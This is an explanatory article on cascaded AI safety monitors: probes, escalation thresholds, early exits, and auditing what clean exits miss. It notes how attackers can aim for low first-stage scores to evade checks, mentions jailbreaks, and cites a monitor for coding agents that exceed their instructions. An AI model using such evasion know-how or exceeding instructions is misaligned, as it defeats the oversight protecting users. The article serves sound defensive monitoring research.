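# Early termination in cascaded AI monitors: evasion risk, lost evidence and the division of compute

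## How a cascaded monitor works

An AI monitor checks the traffic of an AI model for signs of harm while the model is in use. A cascaded monitor, or cascade, does this in stages, each of which uses more computing power than the one before and is usually more accurate. The first stage examines every item. If its result is clear enough, analysis of that item stops, which is called an early exit. Otherwise, the item goes on to a slower stage. A cascade saves computing power because most items exit early.

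Companies run monitors on top of safety training because the training alone fails too often. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the monitoring that Google DeepMind developed against people who use its Gemini models for cyberattacks. They begin by noting that current methods of teaching a model to refuse are not robust enough. Users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts written to get around the refusals.

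Monitors differ in what they read. The one that Kramár and colleagues describe reads only the prompt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to score prompts and responses separately but now scores them together, because some responses look harmless unless they are read with the prompt, which gives their words a second meaning. When a model works as an agent, running commands and opening files on someone's behalf, its actions matter more than its prose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for that case, which reads the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning text that the model writes as it works).

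### Scores and thresholds

A monitor converts whatever it reads into a number called a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5. The monitor flags the item when the score is above a chosen threshold.

Of the scorers now in wide use, a probe needs the least compute. It is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the monitored model, which are the numbers a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) on the way to its next output. A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has to compute its activations anyway, whereas a separate monitoring model has to process the whole text again.

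Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful items that the monitor catches. It also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. Anthropic chose an extreme of this tradeoff when it released Claude Fable 5. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries and rerouted them to a weaker model, knowing that this would frustrate ordinary biologists. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and an update in August 2026 cut the rerouting by about 85%. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier, because moving the threshold only trades one for the other.

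### Rare harm in heavy traffic

Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful. A monitor with a false positive rate of 1% will flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Even if it catches all 100 harmful ones, 99% of its flags are wrong. A monitor that refuses whatever it flags therefore needs a false positive rate far below 1%, and at such a low rate, classifiers that use little compute miss many harmful exchanges.

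In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with language-model monitors. They trained the probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, to pick out conversations that might lead to significant harm. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of such conversations, and the best language-model monitor they tested caught 55%. The probes caught substantially more at false positive rates of 20 to 40%. No company could refuse a fifth of its users, but it might well be able to check a fifth of its traffic a second time. McKenzie and colleagues therefore argue for using probes as a first filter, where a false positive only leads to more computation.

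Kramár and colleagues estimate that running the strong monitor on all traffic could double the cost of serving the model, if the monitor is as capable as the model it watches. A cascade can use an expensive monitor as its second stage because that stage runs on only a small share of the traffic. The first stage can flag far too much, since a flag there does not trigger a refusal.

### From face detection to language models

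Computer vision researchers faced this problem a generation earlier. A face detector has to examine a window of the picture at every position and size at which a face might appear, and almost all of these windows contain only background. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) tested their detector on photographs that contained 507 faces in about 75 million windows, or about one face in every 148,000.

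Viola and Jones's face detector had 38 stages, and it stopped processing an image window as soon as any stage gave a negative result. To show how simple a first stage can be, they built one from two brightness comparisons (the eyes are usually darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose) and lowered its threshold until it kept every face in a validation set. It still rejected 60% of the windows without a face. Across the test photographs, the full detector evaluated an average of 10 of its 6,061 features per window. Viola and Jones credit an earlier detector by Rowley and colleagues, in which a fast network prescreened the image for a slower one.

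Any stage can reject a window as "no face", but a window must pass all 38 stages to count as a face. If an early stage wrongly rejects a face, later stages cannot recover it. Viola and Jones point out that adjusting the last stage's threshold cannot raise the detection rate above what the earlier stages let through, and the same limit applies to every monitor built this way. Unlike the people in the photographs, people who misuse AI may try to avoid detection.

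Early-exit neural networks, which date from 2016, came between the two and let an easy input leave the network partway through. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) draws on both traditions to build a safety monitor from a single formula whose terms grow more complex. The monitor computes the linear part first and adds further terms only while the score stays in an uncertain middle range.

Kramár and colleagues define a cascade with two thresholds for the probe's score, which allow two kinds of early exit. A score at or below the lower threshold produces a final verdict of "harmless" (a clean exit), and a score at or above the upper threshold produces a final verdict of "harmful" (an alarm exit). The cascade sends an input to a language model only if its score falls between the thresholds.

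McKenzie and colleagues also used a middle band, but they centred it on the batch's median score and sent the items nearest that median to the second stage. This worked on their evaluation sets, half of which consisted of high-stakes conversations. In live traffic, where harm is rare, exchanges near the median are ordinary, and the same rule would waste the second stage on them.

The first stage can test for topic rather than harm. In the two-tier system that OpenAI runs on all conversations with GPT-6 Astra, the first tier is a set of fast classifiers that test whether the content concerns biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. If any of them flags the content, it goes to a second model, which is trained to place it in a taxonomy of threats and block what is high-risk. Content that passes the first tier has been judged off topic but has not been checked for harm.

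### One exchange through Anthropic's cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented production system. Anthropic built the system to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the published version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose a student asks how a pesticide acts on the nervous system. As Sonnet 4.5 answers, a linear probe computes a score from the model's activations at every token. The system keeps a running average of these scores so that one odd token cannot trigger the monitor. In most exchanges, the average never crosses the threshold, so the model finishes its answer and the user notices nothing.

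Suppose, though, that this answer wanders into how nerve agents work and the average does cross. The system then escalates the exchange to the second stage, a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier processes the text of both sides and produces a logit of its own. The final score mixes the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

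Suppose the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3. The combined score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25, so if the cut-off for refusal is 0, the student gets the rest of the answer. If the classifier's logit were −2, the combined score would be +0.20 and the system would refuse, even though the classifier's own score clearly indicated "harmless". The probe's score, which caused the escalation, still counts for slightly more than half of the result. Cunningham and colleagues combine the scores because, on a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks than either did alone.

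The probe cannot refuse anything by itself. This cascade has clean exits and no alarm exits, as in the face detector.

Cunningham and colleagues ran a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic without acting on it, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The escalation rate, the share of all traffic that the first stage passes to the second, was about 5.5%. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalated and 500 flagged for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe escalated.

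The first stage, a probe, is overruled 99 times in 100. This is by design, because the designers set its threshold low. Used alone at that threshold, the probe would have refused one exchange in 18. An earlier cascade by the same team, which used a small language model instead of the probe, escalated even more exchanges, around 10%.

Anthropic's public summary describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The two are close if nearly all traffic is harmless. But the figure includes both false alarms and correct refusals, and it provides no information about harmful exchanges among the 945,000 that left after the first stage. Evidence about those has to come from other sources, such as the team's red-teaming, in which hired attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

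### When the verdict falls

Anthropic's cascade is a live monitor, meaning it can stop a response before the user has all of it. OpenAI uses a variant for higher-risk uses. When a classifier on GPT-6 Astra's activations fires, OpenAI pauses the stream of text, runs a separate check, and then either blocks the response or lets it resume. Live monitors have to work quickly because checking also delays responses to innocent questions.

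An offline monitor reviews material afterwards. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes one that reviews the sessions of OpenAI's own coding agents after they end and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. Such a monitor can be slow and thorough and use the whole session, but it can't prevent anything in the session it reviews. Many developers use both real-time and offline monitors. Anthropic has paired real-time blocking classifiers with more powerful offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks the real-time ones missed.

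OpenAI's newer misalignment monitor, which looks for agents that exceed their instructions, falls between the two. It runs alongside the agent without delaying it and can pause or end the conversation when it finds something serious. OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

A second difference is how much of the text exists when the monitor scores it. McKenzie and colleagues produce one verdict per finished text, and their best probes combine evidence from all its tokens. A monitor that has to interrupt a response needs a running verdict while the model is still writing. This is harder to train because the labels in the training data apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges share the same opening and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5, even though the opening is harmless.

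Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by weighting each token in training by the exponential of its smoothed score. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then have almost no weight, so the probe can give the opening a low score with little penalty. Confident false alarms are weighted heavily, which is appropriate because a single flag cuts off the rest of the response.

With a running verdict, a low score at token 50 means only that the monitor has found nothing so far. A text reaches the clean exit only if it ends without the score ever crossing the threshold. The end of a chat response is obvious, but the end of an agent's work may not be when it spans hundreds of separate requests. OpenAI reports that its misalignment monitor cannot join some API requests into one trajectory because they carry no lasting conversation identifier.

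### A day of traffic, invented

The published figures do not include the most important number here, which is how many harmful exchanges the monitor clears early as clean. The following example uses the escalation rate Anthropic measured, but all its other figures are invented. The monitor handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
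| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Clean exit after the first stage | 10 | 944,990 | 945,000 |
| Escalated to the second stage | 90 | 54,910 | 55,000 |

The second stage catches 81 of the 90 harmful exchanges that reach it. The cascade's recall is therefore 81%, the product of 90% at the first stage and 90% at the second. Nineteen of the 100 harmful exchanges get through. Nine are second-stage misses, which the better classifier processed and got wrong. The other ten are exit misses, which the first stage let exit as clean, so the second stage never ran on them.

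A miss at either stage does the same immediate damage, but the two kinds of miss need different fixes. A flawless second stage would catch the nine exchanges it now misses but none of the ten missed by the first stage, so improving the second stage alone cannot raise recall above 90%. The first-stage misses are also harder to find. They are scattered among 945,000 exchanges, one in every 94,500, and nothing in the monitor's ordinary output separates them from the rest, whereas the second-stage misses are among only 55,000 exchanges that already have two scores.

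Early termination causes three problems in this example. One is evasion. The first stage clears ten harmful exchanges even when nobody is trying to evade it, and people who learn what earns a low first-stage score can aim for one. If half of the 90 escalated harmful exchanges avoided escalation this way, the escalation rate would fall from 5.5% to 5.4955%, and no operator would notice. Another is missing evidence. If one of the ten later turns up in an investigation, there is no second-stage result to consult, and perhaps no stored text to run the second stage on. The last is misallocated compute. More than 99% of second-stage runs are on harmless exchanges and none are on the ten, and some of that compute might find more harm if it were used on exchanges below the threshold.

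## Deciding which verdicts may end the analysis

An early exit makes the first stage's verdict final, so the designer of a cascade must decide which first-stage verdicts are reliable enough to accept without further analysis.

### Clean exits, alarm exits or both

A cascade with two thresholds ends the analysis with a clean verdict when the score falls below the lower threshold, t0, and with an alarm when the score reaches the upper threshold, t1. Anthropic's cascade has no alarm exits, which is equivalent to setting t1 above every possible score. A cascade does need clean exits, because if t0 is so low that no score can fall below it, nearly all traffic goes to the second stage and the first stage saves little compute. Designers therefore only have to decide whether to allow alarm exits as well.

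Ending the analysis on a wrong clean verdict lets harm through, usually without anyone noticing. A wrong alarm may be easier to notice because the user can complain, but ending the analysis there means refusing an innocent user because of a score from the weakest classifier in the system.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, studied a similar choice between relying on a low-resource check of a language model's answer and running a more resource-intensive one. They prove that a rule with two thresholds is optimal if the score from the low-resource check is calibrated, meaning that 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are positive, and likewise for every other score. To prove this, they compare the expected losses of the three possible actions at each score.

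The same comparison works for a monitor. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful item, F the cost of refusing a harmless one, and c the cost of running the second stage. Assume, as Kiyani and colleagues do, that the second stage is always right. The expected costs are then:

- clear: p × M
- flag: (1 − p) × F
- escalate: c

Clearing has a lower expected loss than escalating when p is below t0 = c/M, and flagging has a lower expected loss than escalating when p is above t1 = 1 − c/F. As an invented example, let the loss be 1 unit for a second-stage run (c), 50 for a false refusal (F) and 10,000 for a miss (M). Then t0 is 0.0001 and t1 is 0.98.

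In the invented day of traffic above, 100 exchanges in a million were harmful, so a t0 of 0.0001 equals the average probability of harm. At that t0, the cascade should clear only exchanges less likely than average to be harmful. Most exchanges still qualify, because a few suspicious ones raise the average.

The upper threshold is much harder to meet. At 0.98, at least 49 of every 50 alarm exits must be correct. A probe that flagged half of the day's 100 harmful exchanges could raise at most one false alarm among the 999,900 harmless ones and still meet the threshold. No probe described so far comes close to that false alarm rate.

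Alarm exits also save very little compute when harm is rare. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the system flagged fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges it escalated. If the probe had flagged exactly those exchanges by itself, it would have saved less than 1% of the second stage's runs.

Speed is a better argument for alarm exits, since they can stop a harmful response at once. But a live monitor can get most of that benefit by pausing the response while the second stage runs, as OpenAI does. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) also separates the alarm from its consequence. Its monitor raises an alarm the first time a running safety score drops below a single threshold. The alarm can then halt the response, call a stronger verifier or bring in a human reviewer, and only halting the response is an alarm exit. For a monitor that refuses users, the sensible default is to let only clean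 verdicts end the analysis early.

### A cascade with both exits

In their cascade, Kramár and colleagues let either verdict end the analysis early. The first stage was a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the second was a language model with a fixed classification prompt.

Their method of setting the thresholds amounts to starting with a cascade that escalates everything and removing language-model calls a few at a time. Each step either clears the lowest-scoring items that still go to the language model or flags the highest-scoring ones, whichever adds less error per call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. The point with the lowest error corresponds to one fixed pair of thresholds.

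With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the best cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and it called Flash on fewer than 10% of prompts. Kramár and colleagues report 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Escalating more prompts than that increased the error.

This error is a weighted average of error rates on several test sets. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on "hard negatives" (harmless security questions that look like attacks) 2. One extra percentage point of ordinary false alarms therefore counts as much as ten points of misses. Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because real attacks are very rare and they wanted the monitor to almost never flag ordinary prompts.

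This is a reasonable choice for a product, but a monitor can have a low weighted error and still miss many attacks. The probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64%. At the same threshold, it missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

The weights also determine which classifier has the lower error. With misses weighted at 5, Flash alone has an error of 2.04%, which is lower than the probe's. Kramár and colleagues had earlier weighted misses at 1, which gave the probe an error of 0.88% and Flash 1.32%, even though the probe then missed 70% of the rewritten attacks. They changed the weight because the misses were so high. Anyone who reuses the result will first need to decide how much a miss matters in their own deployment and recompute the error.

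The 95% confidence intervals also overlap at most operating points, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into the apparent order of the methods. They swept the cascade's thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best point look better than it is, although they argue that this matters little when only one parameter is swept. The study is good evidence that a cascade can roughly match its second stage with a small fraction of the compute, but much weaker evidence that the cascade is more accurate.

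### When uncertainty is a good trigger

The Gemini cascade escalates the items the probe is least certain about. McKenzie and colleagues measured uncertainty by closeness to the median score because their probes were poorly calibrated and mostly underestimated the stakes. They also tried escalating the highest or the lowest scores. Escalating the middle scores gave the most consistent results, but they say they would not recommend that rule for a deployed system.

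A monitor can also measure uncertainty over time. *D²-Monitor* (2026) is built for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it token by token. A simple probe scores every step, and the monitor escalates the text if enough of the scores are uncertain. A more complex probe then processes only the span of steps that contains the uncertain scores. This uses more information than a single final score, but a text that the first probe confidently scores as harmless at every step is still cleared without reaching the second.

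The trouble with all these rules is that uncertainty measures only how likely the first stage is to be wrong. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out what the best rule would be for a cascade of two classifiers. It escalates an item when

P(second stage is right) − P(first stage is right) > c,

where c is again the cost of a second-stage run, this time in units of one error. The rule depends on both classifiers. Consider two items with invented probabilities:

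| | First stage is right | Second stage is right | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| Item B | 80% | 99% | 19 points |

If there is only enough compute to escalate one of them, an uncertainty rule chooses A, while the best choice is B.

Uncertainty does give the right order when the second stage is equally likely to be right on every item, because the gain from escalating then rises exactly as the first stage's chance of being right falls. A perfect second stage meets this condition, which is why thresholds on the score alone were enough in the cost comparison above. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that with a perfect second stage their rule reduces to Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should abstain.

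They then built three cascades of image classifiers in which this condition fails. In one, the second model was a specialist, trained on all the dog pictures in a large image collection but only a small share of the others. The uncertainty rule kept escalating pictures without dogs, on which the specialist did worse than the first model. A monitor can have the same problem. A second stage fine-tuned to recognise weapons chemistry adds little when the first stage is unsure about a hacking question.

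In another cascade, the training pictures of some classes had random labels, so neither model could do better than chance on those classes. The uncertainty rule used compute on them anyway. The equivalent in monitoring is a policy so vague that human labellers disagree about what it forbids. In the last cascade, the mix of classes changed between training and testing, and the larger model handled the change better than the smaller one.

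Jitkrittum and colleagues improved on uncertainty in all of these settings by training a small extra network to predict when escalation would help. The network takes the first model's output probabilities as input, so running it takes almost no compute. It brought little or no gain when both models were generalists. It also overfitted badly in one experiment, where the second model had been trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures and its strengths were harder to predict.

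Their fix does not carry over directly to a monitor. An image classifier with 1,000 classes produces 1,000 probabilities, and the pattern among them can be a clue to the kind of picture. A monitor that separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones produces a single score. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one both score 0.01, any rule that uses only the score has to treat them alike. To escalate the harmful one, the cascade would have to escalate everything that scores 0.01, which may be most of the traffic. An uncertainty rule therefore fails when a verdict is confidently wrong, which is the usual form of an exit miss. The cascade needs other information to tell the two exchanges apart.

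### Predicting the gain from a second opinion

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gets that information from the monitored model's activations. It defines an item's delegation value as the probability the second stage assigns to the correct label minus the probability the first stage assigns to it. A value of +1 means the first stage was confidently wrong and the second confidently right. A negative value means that replacing the first score with the second would make the result worse.

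An item's delegation value depends on its correct label, which is unknown for live items. Pona and colleagues therefore computed the value for 1,380 labelled examples and trained a second probe to predict it. This probe reads the same activations as the safety probe but has its own weights. The cascade escalates an item when the predicted value is above a threshold.

Two of their examples, both from a test on McKenzie and colleagues' task of identifying high-stakes conversations, show the difference. The test had enough compute to escalate 20% of each batch of 128, or about 26 items.

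In one conversation, a user asks for the best way to damage someone's car and the assistant explains how. The safety probe gave the conversation a score close to 0, so it ranked only 100th for uncertainty and the uncertainty rule did not escalate it. The second stage would have scored it very close to 1, and the delegation-value probe did escalate it.

The other is a radiology report on a wrist, correctly labelled low-stakes. The safety probe correctly scored it at 0.051. Because that score was fairly close to the batch's median, the report ranked 24th for uncertainty and went to the second stage, which wrongly scored it at almost 1. The report's delegation value was about (1 − 1) − (1 − 0.051), or −0.95. The delegation-value probe predicted −0.66 and kept the first verdict.

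Pona and colleagues mainly compare their full method with McKenzie and colleagues' uncertainty rule, using Gemma-3-27B as the second stage. With a budget for escalating 35% of items, the full method improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and AUROC by 4.0 points. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes item scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Almost all of the gain came from the new signal, since simply ranking each batch by predicted delegation value and escalating the top 35% improved accuracy by 2.8 points and AUROC by 3.8.

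The method helped more when the second stage was poor. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that did worse on this task than the safety probe, the method gained 6.6 points of accuracy and 4.4 of AUROC at the same budget. The cascade also escalated only about 35% of items even when the budget allowed 80%, whereas the uncertainty rule always used its whole budget.

These are useful gains, but the delegation-value probe is not a very good predictor. With the stronger second stage, the rank correlation between its predictions and the true values was only 0.33. It also reads the same activations as the safety probe, so both probes will probably miss a harmful request that leaves no trace in those activations.

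Another limitation for a monitor of rare harm is that the definition gives correcting a miss the same delegation value as correcting a false alarm. Half of the items in Pona and colleagues' test sets are high-stakes, so the two kinds of correction have similar chances to occur. In live traffic, nearly all of the first stage's errors may be false alarms, and a probe trained on that traffic could learn to predict little besides false alarms. A designer who cares more about misses should give them more weight in the training target.

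### Replacing the first score or averaging

Once the second stage has run, a cascade has two scores for the same item. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the language model's verdict replaces the probe's. McKenzie and colleagues average the two scores, and Anthropic's system takes a weighted average of logits.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried replacement and taking the higher of the two scores, but averaging was most consistently the best method. Averaging helps because the two classifiers make different mistakes, as in Anthropic's system. In their tests, adding a second stage often improved the result even when that stage alone performed worse than the probe.

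But averaging also weakens good corrections. Under Pona and colleagues' definition, replacement changes the probability of the correct label by the full delegation value, and averaging changes it by half that value. In the conversation about the car, the probe's score was about 0 and the second stage's was about 1, so the average is about 0.5. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 could return either verdict on a request that its better classifier had recognised with near certainty. Averaging also leaves the wrist report misclassified, since the average of 0.051 and 1 is about 0.53, which is still above the threshold.

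Pona and colleagues' main comparison mixes the two questions, because their own method replaces scores while the uncertainty rule averages them. So they repeated the comparison with the same merging rule for both methods. Under either rule, predicted delegation value still did better than uncertainty at low and moderate budgets. Replacement did the most damage when a weak second stage received badly chosen items. Averaging limited that damage, but every useless call still used compute.

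The choice therefore depends on how far the second stage can be trusted on the items escalated to it. Replacing the first stage's score with the second's makes sense if the second stage is clearly better on those items, especially if escalation is meant to correct confident mistakes. Averaging the scores is safer if the two stages are about equally good, or if nobody has measured the second stage on escalated items separately. Accuracy on all traffic is the wrong figure to use, because escalated items are not typical of that traffic.

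### Exits inside a single probe

A single model can provide both stages. The classifier in *Beyond Linear Probes* is a truncated polynomial whose first term is an ordinary linear probe. The second term adds weighted products of pairs of activations, the third adds products of three, and so on up to the fifth. Each term adds to the logit from the terms before it, so the later stages adjust the first score without replacing it.

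Training proceeds one term at a time, with the earlier terms frozen. An early exit uses an incomplete sum as its verdict, and these sums were unreliable classifiers when the researchers trained all five terms together.

The monitor goes on to the next term when its result is in the uncertain middle band, between τ and 1 − τ. With τ at 0.1, for example, the monitor stops with a clean exit at 0.1 or below and with an alarm exit at 0.9 or above. The band is symmetric, so it suits a monitor for which a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. In the comparison above, the limits were far from symmetric, with t0 at 0.0001 and t1 at 0.98. A designer using this kind of probe could set the two limits separately, or drop the upper one.

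On a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, the cascaded polynomial often matched the full one while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe. However, the full polynomial was only a little better than the linear probe. On Gemma-3-27B, F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 88.03 for the linear probe to 88.86 for all five terms. On Qwen3-30B, it rose from 85.53 to 85.57. Adding terms sometimes made the result worse.

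Stopping early saves little compute here too, since even the full polynomial needs far less than a language model. Its stages all use the same average of the prompt's activations, so the later stages are a less independent check than a model that reads the text. The researchers suggest adding a language model as a final stage. The polynomial would then be a somewhat better first stage, and its clean exits would need the same scrutiny as any other probe's.

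### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Whatever signal triggers escalation, someone has to choose the threshold. If they try several on a labelled sample and keep the one with the best results, it may do worse on new traffic, because the best performer has usually benefited from some luck.

Pona and colleagues use a statistical test to guard against this. They start with 100 candidate thresholds and labelled data that played no part in training. On one part of the data, they measure each candidate's escalation rate and performance, and discard any candidate that another beats on both. On the rest, they test the survivors in order, beginning with the one that escalates least. Each test checks whether the data rule out an escalation rate above the budget. They stop at the first candidate that fails and, from those that passed, choose the one that performed best on the first part of the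 data.

The test builds in a safety margin. The experiments had about 555 examples for it. For a budget of 35% and a 10% chance of error, a threshold passes only if it escalates no more than about 32% of those examples. This guarantees, with a probability of at least 90%, that the chosen threshold will keep the true escalation rate within the budget.

The method can also work in reverse, guaranteeing a minimum accuracy while keeping escalation low. Pona and colleagues tried this with a target of 80% accuracy on 500 random splits of their data. Their method missed the target in 5.6% of the trials, compared with 43.6% for the obvious method. But it escalated 45% of items instead of 21%, and in a third of the trials no threshold passed the test.

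The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and future inputs are independent draws from the same population. Without this assumption, the escalation rate or accuracy measured on the calibration set may not hold for future traffic. Ordinary drift already weakens this assumption, as when a new product brings new kinds of users. Attackers can violate it more severely, because they will try inputs until they find some that get a clean exit, and those inputs may be unlike anything in the calibration set.

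Even when the assumption holds, a guarantee about averages can be of little use. In the invented day of traffic, a monitor that cleared every exchange would be 99.99% accurate and miss every harmful one. A useful guarantee would specify a minimum recall, which requires a calibration set with enough harmful examples, including attacks.

Kiyani and colleagues offer a guarantee that does not depend on what future inputs look like. Their method adjusts its thresholds as it runs and sends a small random share of early exits to the expensive check anyway. In a monitor, the lower threshold would move only when the second stage finds a harmful item. It would drop if that item scored low enough for a clean exit, so that fewer items exit, and rise slightly otherwise. With a target of 5% exit misses, the downward step is 19 times the upward one, so the threshold settles where about one harmful item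 in 20 scores low enough to exit. The method gives more weight to harmful items found through random checks, to make up for those that exited unchecked.

The resulting limit applies to the share of harmful items that exit as clean, so a large volume of harmless traffic cannot dilute it. It holds even if users change their behaviour in response to the monitor's verdicts. But it covers only harmful items that the second stage would recognise as harmful, and it limits the average since the start, with some allowance for chance. When harmful items are rare, the random checks seldom find one, so a new kind of attack can succeed many times before the threshold moves.

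## Measuring what early exits miss

To choose a threshold for clean exits, or to check that an existing one still works, an operator needs to know how many harmful items exit early. A cascade in normal operation doesn't produce this count, because only escalated items get a second verdict.

### Why a cascade's logs overstate its recall

Suppose reviewers label all 55,000 exchanges escalated on the invented day of traffic above and find 90 harmful ones. The second stage caught 81 of these, so the operator calculates a recall of 90%. The true recall is 81 of 100, or 81%, because another ten harmful exchanges left after the first stage and nobody labelled them.

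The logs are even less useful for judging the first stage. They contain a second verdict on a harmful exchange only if the first stage escalated it, so the first stage's recall calculated from those verdicts is always 100%. The first stage could get much worse without any visible change in the logs. If it cleared 50 of the 100 harmful exchanges and the second stage caught 45 of the other 50, the operator would again calculate a recall of 90%, but the cascade's true recall would be 45%.

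Reading more of the transcripts a monitor flags does not show what it misses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what AI companies have published about monitoring their own internal agents. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Because these transcripts were all flagged, reading them can reveal false alarms but no misses.

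### Verification bias and selective labels

Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. Patients with an abnormal result usually get a biopsy, but most patients with a normal result do not, so nobody learns how many cases the test missed. Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction for it in 1983.

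In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) explain the correction with an invented screening programme of 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. The scan is normal in the other 400, but 40 of them have a biopsy anyway, which finds disease in five. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, or 91%.

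The correction extends each group's biopsy results to the whole group. Biopsies found disease in 50 of the 75 patients tested after abnormal scans, which implies about 67 cases among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. They found disease in five of the 40 tested after normal scans, which implies about 50 cases among all 400 patients with normal scans. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

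Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had the bias without their authors recognising it. Another review found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

In machine learning, the related problem is called selective labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them, so judges' decisions determine which outcomes anyone can study. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns the prediction of heart disease, treats selective labels and verification bias as closely related. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, identifies the core difficulty as evaluating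 a decision system with data collected under that system.

Selection bias is in one respect easier to correct in a cascade than in a court, because a cascade escalates on a recorded score, whereas judges may react to things that no record contains. But judges differ in how readily they release people, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use those differences to compare human decisions with a model's predictions. A cascade applies one threshold to every case, so it has no equivalent of the lenient judge, or of the 40 patients who had a biopsy despite a normal scan, unless the operator deliberately checks some of the clean exits.

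### Weighting by the chance of selection

An audit sample provides the missing data. The operator selects some clean exits at random, with known probability, and sends them to the second stage or a human anyway. If every exit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, each harmful one in the sample represents about 1,000 in the traffic. More generally,

estimated exit misses = Σ 1/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the harmful items in the sample and πᵢ is item i's chance of selection. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The biopsy correction is an example of it: each biopsied patient with a normal scan represents 400/40, or ten, patients.

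The estimate is right on average. An exit miss enters the sample with probability π and adds 1/π to the sum when it does, so its expected contribution is 1. This holds for any probabilities, as long as none is zero.

The method of Begg and Greenes assumes that only the test result determines who gets verified. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that researchers cannot test such an assumption with the data they have. An operator can ensure that the assumption holds by using a random number generator to select exits for review. It no longer holds if selected items drop out, for example because someone has deleted the text or reviewers skip the difficult cases.

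### Using the first stage's scores to aim the audit

Sampling exits uniformly at random finds almost no misses when harm is this rare. Auditing 0.1% of the 945,000 clean exits means reviewing 945 a day. The chance that the sample includes any of the ten exit misses is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. On about 99 days out of 100, the operator finds no exit misses and estimates recall at 90%. On the remaining day, a single miss in the sample is scaled up to 1,000, and estimated recall falls to 81/(90 + 1,000), or 7%. The estimated number of exit misses averages ten a day, but each day's estimate is either zero or at least 1,000.

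Cronin and Vickers found similar instability even with a common disease. In their example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 with normal scans raises the corrected recall from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which a tenth had the disease and a tenth had a biopsy. The 95% confidence intervals for the corrected AUROC contained the true value 77% of the time.

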